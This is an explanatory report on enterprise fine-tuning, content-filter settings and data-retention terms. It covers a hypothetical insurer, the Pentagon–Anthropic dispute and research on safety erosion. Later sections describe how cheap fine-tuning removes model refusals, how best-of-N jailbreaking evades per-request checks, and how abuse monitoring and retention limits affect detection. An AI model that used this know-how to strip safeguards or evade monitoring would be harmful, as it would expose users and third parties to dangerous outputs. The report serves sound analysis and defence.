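# Enterprise demand for fine-tuning, adjustable safety filters and zero data retention in AI models

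## Three kinds of customisation and the safeguards they affect

A large language model is a computer program trained on a very large body of text to answer written prompts. Few companies that use these models build their own. Most pay a provider, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, which runs the model on its servers and returns an answer to each prompt. The provider also sets the default model weights (the numbers, adjusted in training, that determine how the model responds), the default safety filters, and how long it stores prompts and answers by default.

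Many enterprise buyers want customised models. Some want fine-tuning, which changes an existing model's weights by training it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples or rewards. Some want to adjust the content filters, which are separate classifiers that check prompts or answers and can block or label them. Others want zero data retention (ZDR), terms under which the provider does not keep prompts or answers after processing a request, apart from stated exceptions. A customised deployment is a model in use with any of these changes, made at a buyer's request.

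Buyers usually ask for customisation for ordinary reasons, such as house style, medical vocabulary or a duty of confidentiality. But each change also affects a safeguard, meaning anything meant to prevent or detect harmful use. This raises the questions of whether demand from buyers pushes providers into weakening their safeguards, and who is responsible if a customised deployment harms somebody.

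Two changes in 2026 took options away from buyers, which complicates the first question. OpenAI closed its self-serve fine-tuning service to new organisations on 7 May and will stop accepting new training jobs from existing customers on 6 January 2027. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, in force since 9 June, requires even buyers with zero data retention terms to accept 30 days of retention if they want the company's most capable models.

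### The parties, and an insurer

Suppose a health insurer wants an assistant to summarise telephone calls for its claims handlers and answer policyholders' questions about their claims. The insurer wants to train the model on transcripts of its calls so that the summaries use its codes and wording. It also wants the assistant to be able to discuss injury and self-harm, which routinely come up in health claims. Finally, it wants the provider to keep no patient data.

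The insurer is hypothetical, but developers have reported similar filter problems. Donoher (2025), in *Updates to content filtering*, a post on a Microsoft support forum, described a tool that turned incident reports into structured data. The filter blocked the same report for suspected self-harm about 60% of the time, which Donoher thought was probably because it described injuries. The prompt later began to pass, although nobody on his side had changed it or the settings. Elhanafy (2025), in *Handling Content Filters for generating SOAP Notes for a Medical Use Case*, wanted to turn recorded appointments into SOAP notes, a standard layout for clinical records, and still got unstable results after setting the self-harm filter to its lowest blocking level. Two forum posts can't show how common such over-blocking (the refusal or filtering of legitimate requests) is, but they describe work similar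 to the insurer's.

Several parties stand between the model and anyone it might hurt. The provider trains the model, including to refuse some requests. A cloud reseller, such as Microsoft, Amazon or Google, may sell access to another company's model and run it in its own data centres. The insurer is the buyer, and its claims handlers and policyholders are the end users. Third parties, such as a policyholder's child whose injury appears in a transcript or a relative whom a caller threatens, never use the assistant.

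Microsoft states that OpenAI cannot access the prompts, answers or training data of customers who use the OpenAI models Microsoft hosts. If the insurer buys through Microsoft, OpenAI has trained the model's refusals but cannot see how anyone uses the model, so Microsoft has to spot misuse. Microsoft's *How to configure content filters with Azure OpenAI Service* also makes customers responsible for keeping their applications within its code of conduct, and OpenAI makes buyers who opt out of ordinary logging responsible for their own users' compliance with its policies. These terms divide duties between the companies that sign them, and the child in the transcript is not a party to them.

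### The path of a request

An insurer might use an OpenAI model through Foundry, Microsoft's cloud platform for AI models. A claims handler pastes in the transcript of a call from a father whose teenage son needed stitches after cutting his own forearm, and asks for a summary.

A classifier scores the prompt for harmful content before the model's answer can reach anyone. Microsoft sorts the main content risks into hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, and a filter can either label what it detects or block it. If the filter blocks this prompt, the handler gets no summary. There is a clear risk of a mistake here, because a transcript in which a patient denies suicidal thoughts contains much the same words as one in which a patient expresses them.

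If the prompt passes, the model produces an answer or a refusal. Any refusal at this stage comes from the same weights that produce the summaries, not from a separate component. The model is stateless, so it retains nothing of the transcript once the answer is complete. A second filter then checks the answer before the handler sees it. For agents, which are models that can operate other software, Foundry can also check the instructions sent to a tool and the material the tool returns.

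Abuse monitoring, the provider's or reseller's review of traffic for signs of misuse, works on a longer timescale. Microsoft feeds the classifiers' results into a system that checks how often harmful content appears in a customer's traffic, how severe it is, and whether it looks intentional. Repeated jailbreak attempts (prompts designed to get round a model's refusals) are one sign of intent. When a pattern looks suspicious, another AI model may review a sample of the prompts and answers. If that review doesn't produce a confident enough result, authorised employees may read flagged material from a separate store. When Microsoft confirms abuse, it emails the customer and usually offers a chance to explain or fix the problem. Customers can lose access for severe or repeated abuse.

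When a customer buys directly from OpenAI, the company by default keeps abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days, or longer where the law or the prevention of harm requires it. These logs may include prompts and answers.

The three kinds of customisation act at different points on this path.

| Customisation | What it changes | What it leaves in place |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | The refusals in the model's weights | Filters on prompts and answers; abuse monitoring |
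| Filter settings | What the classifiers block | The model's refusals; abuse monitoring |
| Retention terms | What people can review later | The model's refusals; filters; automated checks made as the request passes |

The "zero" retention in the last row rarely means zero monitoring. Anthropic keeps the results of its safety classifiers even for ZDR customers. OpenAI scans images and files for child sexual abuse material and holds suspected images for manual review, whatever the buyer's terms. Microsoft exempts customers approved for "modified abuse monitoring" from storage and human review, but automated review may continue, and the company warns that the exemption may make detection less accurate.

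Zero data retention mainly removes the ability to compare many requests. Anthropic's retention policy gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of one prompt, hoping that one will work. Each attempt may look harmless or merely odd, so someone has to keep the attempts and compare them to detect the attack.

Each layer can also catch failures that the others miss, so a buyer who changes several at once takes a larger risk than the table shows. If the insurer lowers its self-harm filter, it relies more on the model's own refusals. If fine-tuning has also weakened those refusals, a dangerous answer can reach a policyholder, and without a stored log, the provider may never find out. The insurer could still keep its own records, because ZDR restricts only the provider.

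### Two ways to fine-tune

In supervised fine-tuning the model learns to imitate example answers. The buyer uploads pairs, each with a prompt and the answer it would have liked, and training adjusts the weights to make those answers more probable. In symbols, it lowers the sum of −log *p*(*yₜ* | *x*, *y* before *t*), where *x* is the prompt and *yₜ* is the answer's *t*-th token (a word or piece of a word). A token that the model already found likely adds little to the sum. An unexpected one adds a lot, so the model changes most where its habits differ most from the examples. For the insurer, one training pair might be:

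- **Input:** a call transcript reporting a fall from a ladder on 3 March and a broken left wrist.
- **Example answer:** "Accidental injury, fracture of left wrist, date of loss 3 March. Request radiology report."

OpenAI accepts as few as 10 such examples and recommends starting with 50 good ones.

Reinforcement fine-tuning replaces the example answer with a score. As OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* explains it, the platform samples several answers to each prompt, a grader written by the buyer gives each answer a number, and an update to the weights makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less so. The grader can be a simple rule, another AI model, or a mixture. OpenAI's own example, a system that answers questionnaires about a company's security, gives half the score for the right verdict and half for a second model's mark on the explanation. With the same split,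 the insurer's version could run:

- **Input:** the same transcript, with the correct claim code visible only to the grader.
- **Scores:** right code with a half-adequate explanation, 0.75; wrong code with a perfect explanation, 0.5.

Training would then favour the first answer. This method works only when the model sometimes succeeds at the task, so that the grader has something to reward, and when experts agree on the answers. They probably agree on claim codes but not on the right tone for a reply to a distressed father, for which a set of good examples may work better.

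OpenAI supports reinforcement fine-tuning, the newer method, only on o4-mini, a 2025 model. In May 2026, Microsoft also listed GPT-5 as supporting it, in a private preview.

By itself, neither procedure protects behaviour that the buyer leaves out of the training examples or the grader. A set of a thousand claim summaries contains no examples of refusals, and a grader that checks claim codes gives full marks to a correctly coded answer even if the model would no longer refuse to describe a lethal dose.

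### Why further training can alter refusals

Providers train models to refuse using the same two methods they sell to customers, supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI did this for GPT-5. OpenAI first used supervised fine-tuning on examples in which the model reasons through a written safety policy before answering. It then used reinforcement learning with the reward *r* = *h* × *s*, where *h* scores helpfulness and *s* scores compliance with the policy, each between 0 and 1. A seriously unsafe answer therefore gets no reward however helpful it is (0.9 × 0 = 0), while a refusal that offers a safe alternative can still score well (0.6 × 1 = 0.6). Training with the insurer's grader would later change the same weights by the same kind of update, but without *s* in the reward.

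Before safety training, models answer most harmful requests. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) gave 330 harmful instructions to raw and safety-trained versions of two small open-weight models, which anyone can download, retrain and run without the developer's filters. The harmful-response rate, the share of harmful requests a model answers instead of refusing, was 68.6% for raw Llama-2-7B and 0% for the safety-trained version. For Gemma-7B, it fell from 85.4% to 2.1%.

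Much of the safety training had taught the models how to begin a reply. When the researchers forced the raw models to begin every answer with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rates dropped to 2.1% and 1.0% without any safety training. A token-by-token comparison also showed that the raw and trained models differed far more over the first few tokens of an answer than later on. Fine-tuning therefore has little to undo, which helps explain why six update steps on deliberately harmful examples were enough to remove most of the refusals from the trained Llama model.

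Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, offer a reason for the fragility. A stock refusal is nearly the same sentence whatever the request, and they argue that a model learns it in isolation, with little connection to the meaning of the prompt. In their tests, a model learned a fixed refusal about as fast as an unrelated fixed sentence, within roughly 100 steps. They also measured how strongly each kind of training target pulls on the weights of the model's output layer. The pull was 58.6 for a fixed refusal, 54.4 for an arbitrary string and 7.3 for a safe reply written for the particular prompt. The prompt-specific replies also survived later training better, although the pull measurements alone cannot separate the effect of wording from that of length.

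If this result carried over to newer models, their refusals would be more durable, since training like GPT-5's rewards explained refusals and partial answers over a stock apology. But Zhang and colleagues worked with models of seven or eight billion parameters, far smaller than those most enterprises now rent, so a buyer should treat this durability as a hypothesis to test on its own deployment.

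### Where the insurer's requests collide

The insurer's three requested changes affect one another, and the first conflict is between training and retention. OpenAI does not offer ZDR for fine-tuning jobs or the files uploaded to them, and it keeps that material until the customer deletes it. A promise to keep no patient data could therefore be broken by the thousands of transcripts used to train the model, even if it held for every question a claims handler asks. Through Microsoft, the training files are stored under the insurer's own cloud account, where it can delete them at any time, but they are still on a vendor's servers during training. Removing names and other identifying details before upload would reduce the exposure with either provider.

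The insurer may also have trouble training a model to discuss self-harm. Microsoft automatically screens training data and can reject a file for harm types that include self-harm and violence. It then tests the finished model in simulated conversations before anyone can deploy it. The insurer's most useful transcripts, which cover overdoses and assaults, are the most likely to fail the data screening, and removing them would leave the model untrained on the calls the insurer had trouble with.

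If the insurer had not fine-tuned a model with OpenAI before 7 May 2026, it can no longer start there. It can use a reseller that still offers training, or download an open-weight model and fine-tune and run it on its own machines. With the second option, patient data stays in-house, and no outside provider filters the answers or reviews the logs.

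## Deciding whether customisation is needed

The insurer may not need a customised deployment for everything on its list. It can put its claim codes, wording rules and a few finished summaries into the prompt before each transcript. It can also add document retrieval (often called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG), in which a search program finds relevant passages in the insurer's files and pastes them into the prompt. Neither method changes the provider's default weights, filters or retention terms. Both are also easier to correct than a fine-tuned model. If a claim code changes, someone can edit a document instead of training the model further.

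### Which need calls for which remedy

| Need | What to try first | When fine-tuning may be worth it |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed format | Instructions and examples in the prompt | Errors persist on a large sample of real cases |
| Specialist knowledge | Document retrieval | The model gets the right passages but still misreads the field's language |
| Tone | Sample replies in the prompt | The tone drifts despite the samples |
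| Lower cost | A shorter prompt or a smaller model | Volume is high and instructions fill most of each prompt |
| Fewer refusals | A different model version or filter setting | Rarely, because training can weaken other refusals too |
| Confidentiality | Retention terms, private networks, removal of names | Never for this reason, because training requires another copy of the data |

Getting output in the right format is now the weakest reason to fine-tune a model. *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning* (Sawers, 2026) quotes an email in which OpenAI told developers that models such as GPT-5.5 follow instructions and formats much better than earlier ones, and that prompting had become cheaper and faster. OpenAI was explaining why it was closing a service, so the insurer should check the claim on its own calls, for example by running a few hundred transcripts through a prompted model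 and counting the wrong codes.

Tone is harder to put into instructions. In the OpenAI forum thread *What will happen to the fine tuned projects on Open AI portal*, a developer who creates fictional characters reported using a fine-tuned GPT-4.1 because a prompt and retrieval did not produce a consistent personality.

The most ambitious example of adding specialist knowledge comes from Harvey, which makes AI tools for lawyers. According to OpenAI's *Introducing improvements to the fine-tuning API and expanding our custom models program* (2024), Harvey tried prompting, retrieval and ordinary fine-tuning before building a case-law model with OpenAI. The two companies altered every stage of training and added the equivalent of 10 billion tokens of data. Lawyers preferred the new model's answers to GPT-4's 97% of the time. The insurer would need two million transcripts of 5,000 tokens each to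 match that much data. Most of what it wants the model to know, such as the terms of each policy, is already in documents that a search program can find.

Cost can justify fine-tuning even where prompting works. The job site Indeed fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo to explain its job recommendations. This cut the tokens in each prompt by 80% and let Indeed go from under one million messages a month to about 20 million. Fine-tuning saves tokens by moving instructions from the prompt into the model's weights. If it removes a share *s* of the input tokens, the buyer saves money on input, before the cost of training, as long as the tuned model's price per token is less than 1/(1 − *s*) times the original price. For Indeed, *s* was 0.8, so the limit was five times the original price. Suppose the insurer's transcripts average 6,000 tokens and its instructions 1,500. Training can remove only the instructions,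 so *s* is at most 0.2 and the limit is 1.25 times the original price.

A buyer who wants fewer refusals should first find out which layer is refusing. If a content filter is the cause, as in the insurer's self-harm cases, training the model will not help. In 2025, Anthropic's model Claude refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the CDC was using the general commercial version, not Claude Gov, the version for national security users. Anthropic worked with the government and its partners to make the model usable for the agency's work.

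Confidentiality is usually a reason to choose retrieval over training. Microsoft (2026) now offers a private connection between its search service and Foundry, which keeps queries and the passages they return inside the customer's approved network. With a tuned model, a claims handler who has no right to see a patient's file might extract details from a model trained on it. Microsoft's newest tuning service restricts each tuned model to people who could already see the underlying data.

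### How much demand there is

In August 2023, OpenAI opened its fine-tuning API, which lets buyers fine-tune a model without receiving its weights. OpenAI said that by April 2024, thousands of organisations had trained hundreds of thousands of models. That averages at least ten models per organisation, so many were probably trial runs or successive versions. The total doesn't measure how many went into daily use.

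In February 2026, Microsoft employee davevoutila (2026) wrote in *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* that hundreds of customers had put trillions of tokens through fine-tuned versions of those two models. Even on the lowest reading, that averages about two billion tokens per customer. Both figures come from companies selling the service, and neither company said what share of its customers fine-tune. Together, the figures suggest that many customers experiment with fine-tuning but far fewer use it heavily.

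Laurie Voss of Arize, which sells tools for monitoring AI systems, sees a similar split. According to Sawers, Voss thinks a few companies with their own machine-learning teams are training more than ever, while everyone else has moved to improving the prompts, tools and tests around a model they don't change.

### OpenAI's withdrawal

In 2024 OpenAI expected the vast majority of organisations to develop customised models eventually. In 2025 it still recommended fine-tuning to enterprises, comparing it to tailoring a shop-bought suit. The company later added reinforcement fine-tuning and opened GPT-4.1 nano, its smallest model at the time, to supervised fine-tuning, according to Maginative's *OpenAI Brings Reinforcement Fine-Tuning and GPT-4.1 Nano Fine-Tuning in the API*.

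OpenAI is withdrawing its fine-tuning service in stages. It closed the service to new customers on 7 May 2026, and on 2 July it barred new training jobs for customers that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. Other existing customers can start training jobs until 6 January 2027. Fine-tuned models will work only until OpenAI retires their base models, which it will do on 14 January 2027 for GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and the "mini" versions of both. A customer who trains GPT-4.1 on the last permitted day will therefore have a working model for about a week. OpenAI says that some developers may be able to buy dedicated capacity to keep a model running for longer.

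OpenAI recommends GPT-6 Luna as the replacement for all four models, but says it will add no new models to the fine-tuning platform during the wind-down. Its customers must therefore rebuild with prompts or retrieval, or move to another provider. In the forum thread *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, one developer asked whether the money spent on a fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini had been wasted.

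OpenAI's stated reason for the closure was that fewer uses now require fine-tuning. It did not mention safety in its timetable or in the passage of the email that Sawers quotes. One developer in the thread guessed that the company was short of computing power. The closure removes a way of weakening refusals, but nothing OpenAI has said shows that it acted for that reason. The closure is therefore poor evidence that providers resist buyers on safety grounds. It also doesn't fit the idea that providers simply give in to demand, because OpenAI dropped a service that some customers still wanted.

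### What buyers can still get

Microsoft has kept and extended its fine-tuning offer. In the February post, it promised existing customers that they could fine-tune GPT-4o until at least the end of September 2026 and use the resulting models until 31 March 2027, eleven weeks after OpenAI's shutdown. It advertised itself as the only company that would still fine-tune GPT-4o from April. By the end of May, Microsoft had moved reinforcement fine-tuning of GPT-5 out of preview, with support commitments for production use, but each customer needs approval.

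In June Microsoft introduced a more closely managed service, described in *Frontier Tuning* (2026). Microsoft's engineers help a customer define a task and a way to score it. The system then learns by reinforcement from the customer's workflows in a simulated environment, so mistakes in training do not affect live systems. Early customers include EY, Pearson and McKinsey. Microsoft's human resources department reported that successful task completion rose from 13% to 87%. However, the service also tunes the software and instructions around the model, so this result does not show how much of the gain came from changing the weights, or how well a carefully prompted model would have done.

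Other providers also still offer managed fine-tuning. According to Sawers, in May 2026 Google offered it for Gemini, and Amazon offered it for Claude through its Bedrock service. Two recent open-weight releases give buyers another option. The Next Web reported in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (2026) that Mistral, a French developer, released the model's weights in late October. Amazon released Ergo on 1 December.

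A company in the insurer's position can therefore still fine-tune. It needs Microsoft's approval to train GPT-5, which OpenAI will shut down on its own service on 11 December 2026. OpenAI recommends GPT-6.1 Sol instead. Wherever the company trains, it should ask when the base model will be retired, because it will have to repeat the training and testing on a successor.

### How demand reaches a provider

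A buyer can pressure a provider by leaving, or by pointing to a rival that offers what it wants. Microsoft's promotion of GPT-4o training just before OpenAI withdrew shows how quickly a seller can take advantage of this. A buyer can also shape a product by helping to build it. SK Telecom, a South Korean operator, spent weeks with OpenAI fine-tuning GPT-4 for customer service in Korean, and the customers in Microsoft's preview are helping define what Microsoft will later sell more widely.

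This kind of customisation doesn't have to weaken safeguards. SK Telecom wanted better summaries, which a provider can supply with every filter in place. Requests are harder to handle when the buyer wants a restriction removed. Requests for looser content filters are a common example. The most public request to remove a restriction came from the US Department of Defense, which could also impose sanctions.

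### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, had used Claude Gov since March 2025. Anthropic had already loosened its terms for the department to allow foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. Claude Gov's monitoring could not block anything, and Anthropic could not see the risk scores it recorded. The terms still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, but these prohibitions were contractual, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them.

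In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept two. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance that AI makes possible. It also offered to help the department move to another supplier.

On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told Anthropic that he had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns. He gave it until 27 February to agree. He said he would otherwise designate it a supply-chain risk, a label that shuts a company out of sensitive military systems, or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply the model without restrictions. Anthropic refused. On the day of the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth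 barred military contractors from doing any business with it.

*OpenAI strikes a deal with the Pentagon* (Goldman, 2026) reported that OpenAI reached its own agreement with the department within hours. The contract, quoted in OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), permits use for "all lawful purposes", nearly the same phrase Anthropic had rejected. OpenAI says that the contract also rules out mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, and that the company kept technical controls: the models run only in the cloud, OpenAI operates and updates the classifiers, and its cleared staff take part.

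It isn't clear which company kept the stronger safeguards. OpenAI's clause on autonomous weapons applies only where law or department policy requires human control, so it appears to add little to the government's existing prohibitions. OpenAI says that the contract fixes those rules as they stood when it signed, and that a cloud-only model could not run a fully autonomous weapon. Anthropic's contract had firmer wording, but the company could not check whether the department was complying. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, reportedly called OpenAI's safety layer "safety theater" in an internal memo. OpenAI said that Anthropic should not receive the designation and asked the department to offer every lab the same terms.

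Because of Anthropic's refusal, one partner with a multi-million-dollar annual contract switched to a rival's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, and more than a hundred enterprise customers contacted the company, worried about the sanctions. Anthropic estimated that the sanctions could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars if they remained fully in place.

The courts have split. On 27 August the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. It found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism and had not given it a chance to respond first. The court noted that Anthropic could not access, alter or shut down a model once the department had deployed it. It also said the department was free to choose another vendor.

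On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington voted 2–1 to uphold a separate designation under a different statute. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department had enough grounds to see a national-security risk in keeping Claude in its systems, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The request was still pending in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to grant the request because it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018.

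In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) argues that a military cannot make plans that depend on a supplier that reserves control over lawful uses of a critical system. Anthropic warns that if the appeals ruling stands, any US company risks punishment for refusing a Pentagon demand. Both points can be true. A state has good reason to want dependable suppliers, and it can get them by buying elsewhere, without trying to cut the refusing company off from its other customers.

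The case is unusual evidence of buyers' power. No insurer can bar a provider from doing business with third parties, and the district court found that Anthropic's contracting position alone would not have led to the sanctions. But Anthropic had already given up most of its restrictions before the sanctions, in ordinary negotiation with a valuable customer. When Anthropic refused to give up more, a competitor took the work.

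### Whether open-weight models make refusal pointless

The Pentagon could turn to another provider, and other buyers can turn to an open-weight model. Some people argue from the open-weight option that refusal achieves nothing, which can be true only if the open model is good enough for the task and the buyer can afford it and is competent to run it. They expect the buyer to download a model, remove whatever it dislikes, and run the result where no provider can filter or monitor it, so that the provider loses the sale and the public loses a safeguard.

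How much the capability gap matters depends on the task. The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026) reports that Ergo passed 65% of tasks on Amazon's own coding test, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 passed 85% at ten times the cost. Ergo therefore failed more than twice as often. A buyer who wants software written without supervision would notice the difference, but an insurer that wants a short summary and a claim code might not, especially after training the model.

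Microsoft's results suggest the same. The Decoder's *Build 2026* reports that the company's own reasoning model performs about as well as DeepSeek V3.2, an open-weight model from China, but Microsoft says its tuned models match GPT-5.4 at a tenth of the cost. If so, tuning on a good set of examples can bring a weaker model much closer to a stronger one on a narrow task.

The case for substitution is much weaker when the work needs the strongest model available. The National Security Agency and NASA reportedly began deploying Mythos, which Anthropic was offering for defensive cybersecurity, within weeks of the order to stop using Anthropic's products and after a court had suspended that order. The government could have downloaded an open-weight model at any time, but it evidently thought Mythos could do something the alternatives could not.

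Running a model with free weights still requires expensive machines. At one byte per parameter, Mistral Large 4's weights alone take up about 1,000 gigabytes of memory, while a server with eight 80-gigabyte processors has 640. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) makes training more manageable. The buyer freezes each large weight matrix *W* and trains two thin matrices whose product is added to it. If *W* has 8,000 rows and 8,000 columns, it holds 64 million numbers, while two thin matrices of rank 16 hold 2 × 8,000 × 16 = 256,000, or 0.4% as many. The frozen model must still fit in memory, so a company with modest hardware would choose a smaller model and accept a larger capability gap.

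A buyer can also rent access to an open-weight model. Microsoft, for example, hosts DeepSeek V4 and Kimi 2.6 on Foundry. A reseller can filter prompts and answers for a model it did not develop, so a buyer who switches to an open-weight model may not lose all outside safeguards. The buyer still has to check that the filters work. Microsoft advises customers using open models in one of its preview services to validate the content filters before making the models available to users.

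A buyer that runs the model itself takes over the provider's job of choosing and testing filters, watching for misuse, patching the software and deciding what to do when an answer harms someone. Many companies would rather accept a provider's restrictions than hire a team to do this work. Rinat Abdullin, who runs an AI consultancy, told his followers that fine-tuning works but is too expensive, risky and slow compared with giving a leading model better context and tools.

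Refusing to customise a model therefore does the most good when misuse would require a leading model, or when the buyer lacks the staff to replace one. It does the least good, and can backfire, when the task is narrow and the buyer can run its own model. If a provider refused to adjust its self-harm filter for the insurer, and the insurer moved its policyholders to a self-hosted model with no filter, distressed callers would be less safe.

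## Predicting what fine-tuning will do to safeguards

If the insurer fine-tunes a model, through a provider or on its own machines, it needs to know how the training is likely to affect the model's refusals, which depends largely on the data. Harmful data, such as requests for help with fraud followed by helpful answers, directly trains a model to comply. Harmless data, such as claim summaries, can weaken refusals by accident. Data that is bad in one narrow way, such as code with hidden security holes, can make a model behave badly on unrelated subjects, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment.

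*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) treats weakened refusals and emergent misalignment as related but distinct failures. Weakened refusals are dangerous mainly when someone asks for something dangerous, and nearly all of an insurer's policyholders ask innocent questions. An emergently misaligned model can give harmful answers even to those questions.

### The 2023 experiments

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) were the first to show that harmless training data can weaken refusals, in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's API and the open-weight model Llama-2-7B-Chat. Before and after training, they gave each model 330 harmful instructions, 30 for each of 11 kinds of use that OpenAI's and Meta's policies prohibit. GPT-4 scored each answer's harmfulness from 1 to 5, and the harmful-response rate was the share of answers that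 scored 5.

Fine-tuning on a few harmful examples removed most of the models' refusals. Training GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten examples cost less than $0.20 and raised its rate of harmful responses from 1.8% to 88.8%. Llama's rate rose from 0.3% to 50.0% after ten examples and to 80.3% after fifty.

For harmless data, the researchers used Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of everyday instructions with helpful answers, and LLaVA-Instruct, which contains questions about images. They trained each model on one pass through the data.

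| Model | Harmless training data | Harmful-response rate before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | LLaVA-Instruct | 0% | 18.8% |

The starting rates differ because each dataset came with its own standing instructions to the model. Larger update steps and smaller batches generally made the damage to Llama worse, but extra passes through the data did not reliably do so. Refusals to help with malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning weakened more than other refusals. An insurer would care about fraud in particular, since some policyholders will ask for help exaggerating a claim.

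Several groups have shown in experiments that someone can deliberately remove a model's refusals with training files that pass a provider's screening, so passing does not prove that a file is safe.

### What has held on newer models

Harmless data can still weaken refusals in newer open-weight models, but the size of the effect varies enormously with the training method. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on Alpaca examples and tested them on the 2023 benchmark, with GPT-4o mini as the judge. They compared full fine-tuning, which changes all the weights, with LoRA, which leaves the original weights frozen. They also tested the models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many school and university subjects.

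| Training | Llama: harmful responses | Llama: MMLU score | Qwen: harmful responses | Qwen: MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2% | 68.6% | 7.3% | 74.3% |
| All weights, 100 examples | 75.4% | 55.0% | 63.6% | 69.7% |
| All weights, 5,000 examples | 71.2% | 28.0% | 57.9% | 50.6% |
| LoRA, 100 examples | 2.4% | 68.2% | 4.5% | 74.2% |
| LoRA, 5,000 examples | 44.8% | 65.3% | 9.1% | 71.7% |

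Random guessing on MMLU earns about 25%, so the Llama model that scored 28.0% had lost nearly all the knowledge the exam measures, and any company that checked its work would reject it. The results are more worrying where the models kept most of their general ability, because a buyer who measured only that would probably have approved them. After 100 examples, Qwen lost fewer than five points on the exam, while its harmful-response rate rose by 56 points. Llama with LoRA and 5,000 examples lost about three points and answered nearly half of the harmful requests.

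*Safety Offset Learning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found that ordinary harmless data did only modest damage to safeguards on three small models, including the same Llama 3.1 8B. So a dataset's harmlessness predicts very little by itself. Across these experiments, the result has ranged from slightly more refusals than before fine-tuning to almost none, depending on the model, the number of examples and how strongly the training changed the weights.

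### How harmless examples weaken refusals

Researchers have proposed several mechanisms, and more than one may be at work in the same model.

One way fine-tuning can weaken safeguards is by changing the opening words of an answer. The 2024 experiments by Qi, Panda and colleagues showed that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens. Nearly every example in an ordinary fine-tuning set opens with a direct answer, so fine-tuning makes direct openings more likely after any prompt, including a harmful one. Once the model has begun to comply, it tends to continue. Suppose that after a harmful request a model gives "Sorry" a score of 8 and "Sure" a score of 6, so it refuses. If fine-tuning raises "Sure" to 9, the model complies, even though the score for "Sorry" has not changed.

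Guo and colleagues observed something close to this in a version of Llama that they had given extra safety training. After they tuned it on 100 harmless examples, the signal for refusing still grew from layer to layer, but the signal for complying grew earlier and ended higher. Copying the original model's final-layer activations (the last layer's outputs) into the tuned model restored 96.9% of the original margin in favour of refusal. Making the tuned model begin with "I'm sorry" cut its harmful-response rate from 59.6% to 2.1%. In a version with less safety training, the same opening cut the rate only from 85.7% to 34.9%, so the opening words explain much but not all of the damage. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that fine-tuning also shifts and distorts the internal representations on which refusals depend.

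Fine-tuning on harmless data can also change the weights in ways similar to training on harmful data. Let *g* be the gradient of the loss on a harmless example, and *h* the gradient of the loss on a set of harmful answers. A training step with learning rate *η* moves the weights by −*ηg*, which changes the loss on the harmful answers by about −*η*(*g* · *h*). If the two gradients point in similar directions, *g* · *h* is positive and that loss falls, so the harmful answers become more likely even though the fine-tuning data contains none of them.

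Fine-tuning can damage refusals even if a buyer removes the examples with the most overlap. When Guo and colleagues trained Llama on the 100 Alpaca examples with the least overlap, the harmful-response rate reached 52.7%, compared with 76.2% for 100 random examples. It reached 66.7% when they ranked the examples another way, and in one of the versions with extra safety training, the low-overlap set did slightly more damage than the random one. They conclude that overlap makes the damage worse but is not necessary for it. They think refusals depend on a few directions in the weights near the model's output, which almost any substantial training can disturb. After training on the 100 examples, their measure of how sharply the last layer responds to small weight changes had risen 11.2 times for refusals and only 1.2 times for science questions.

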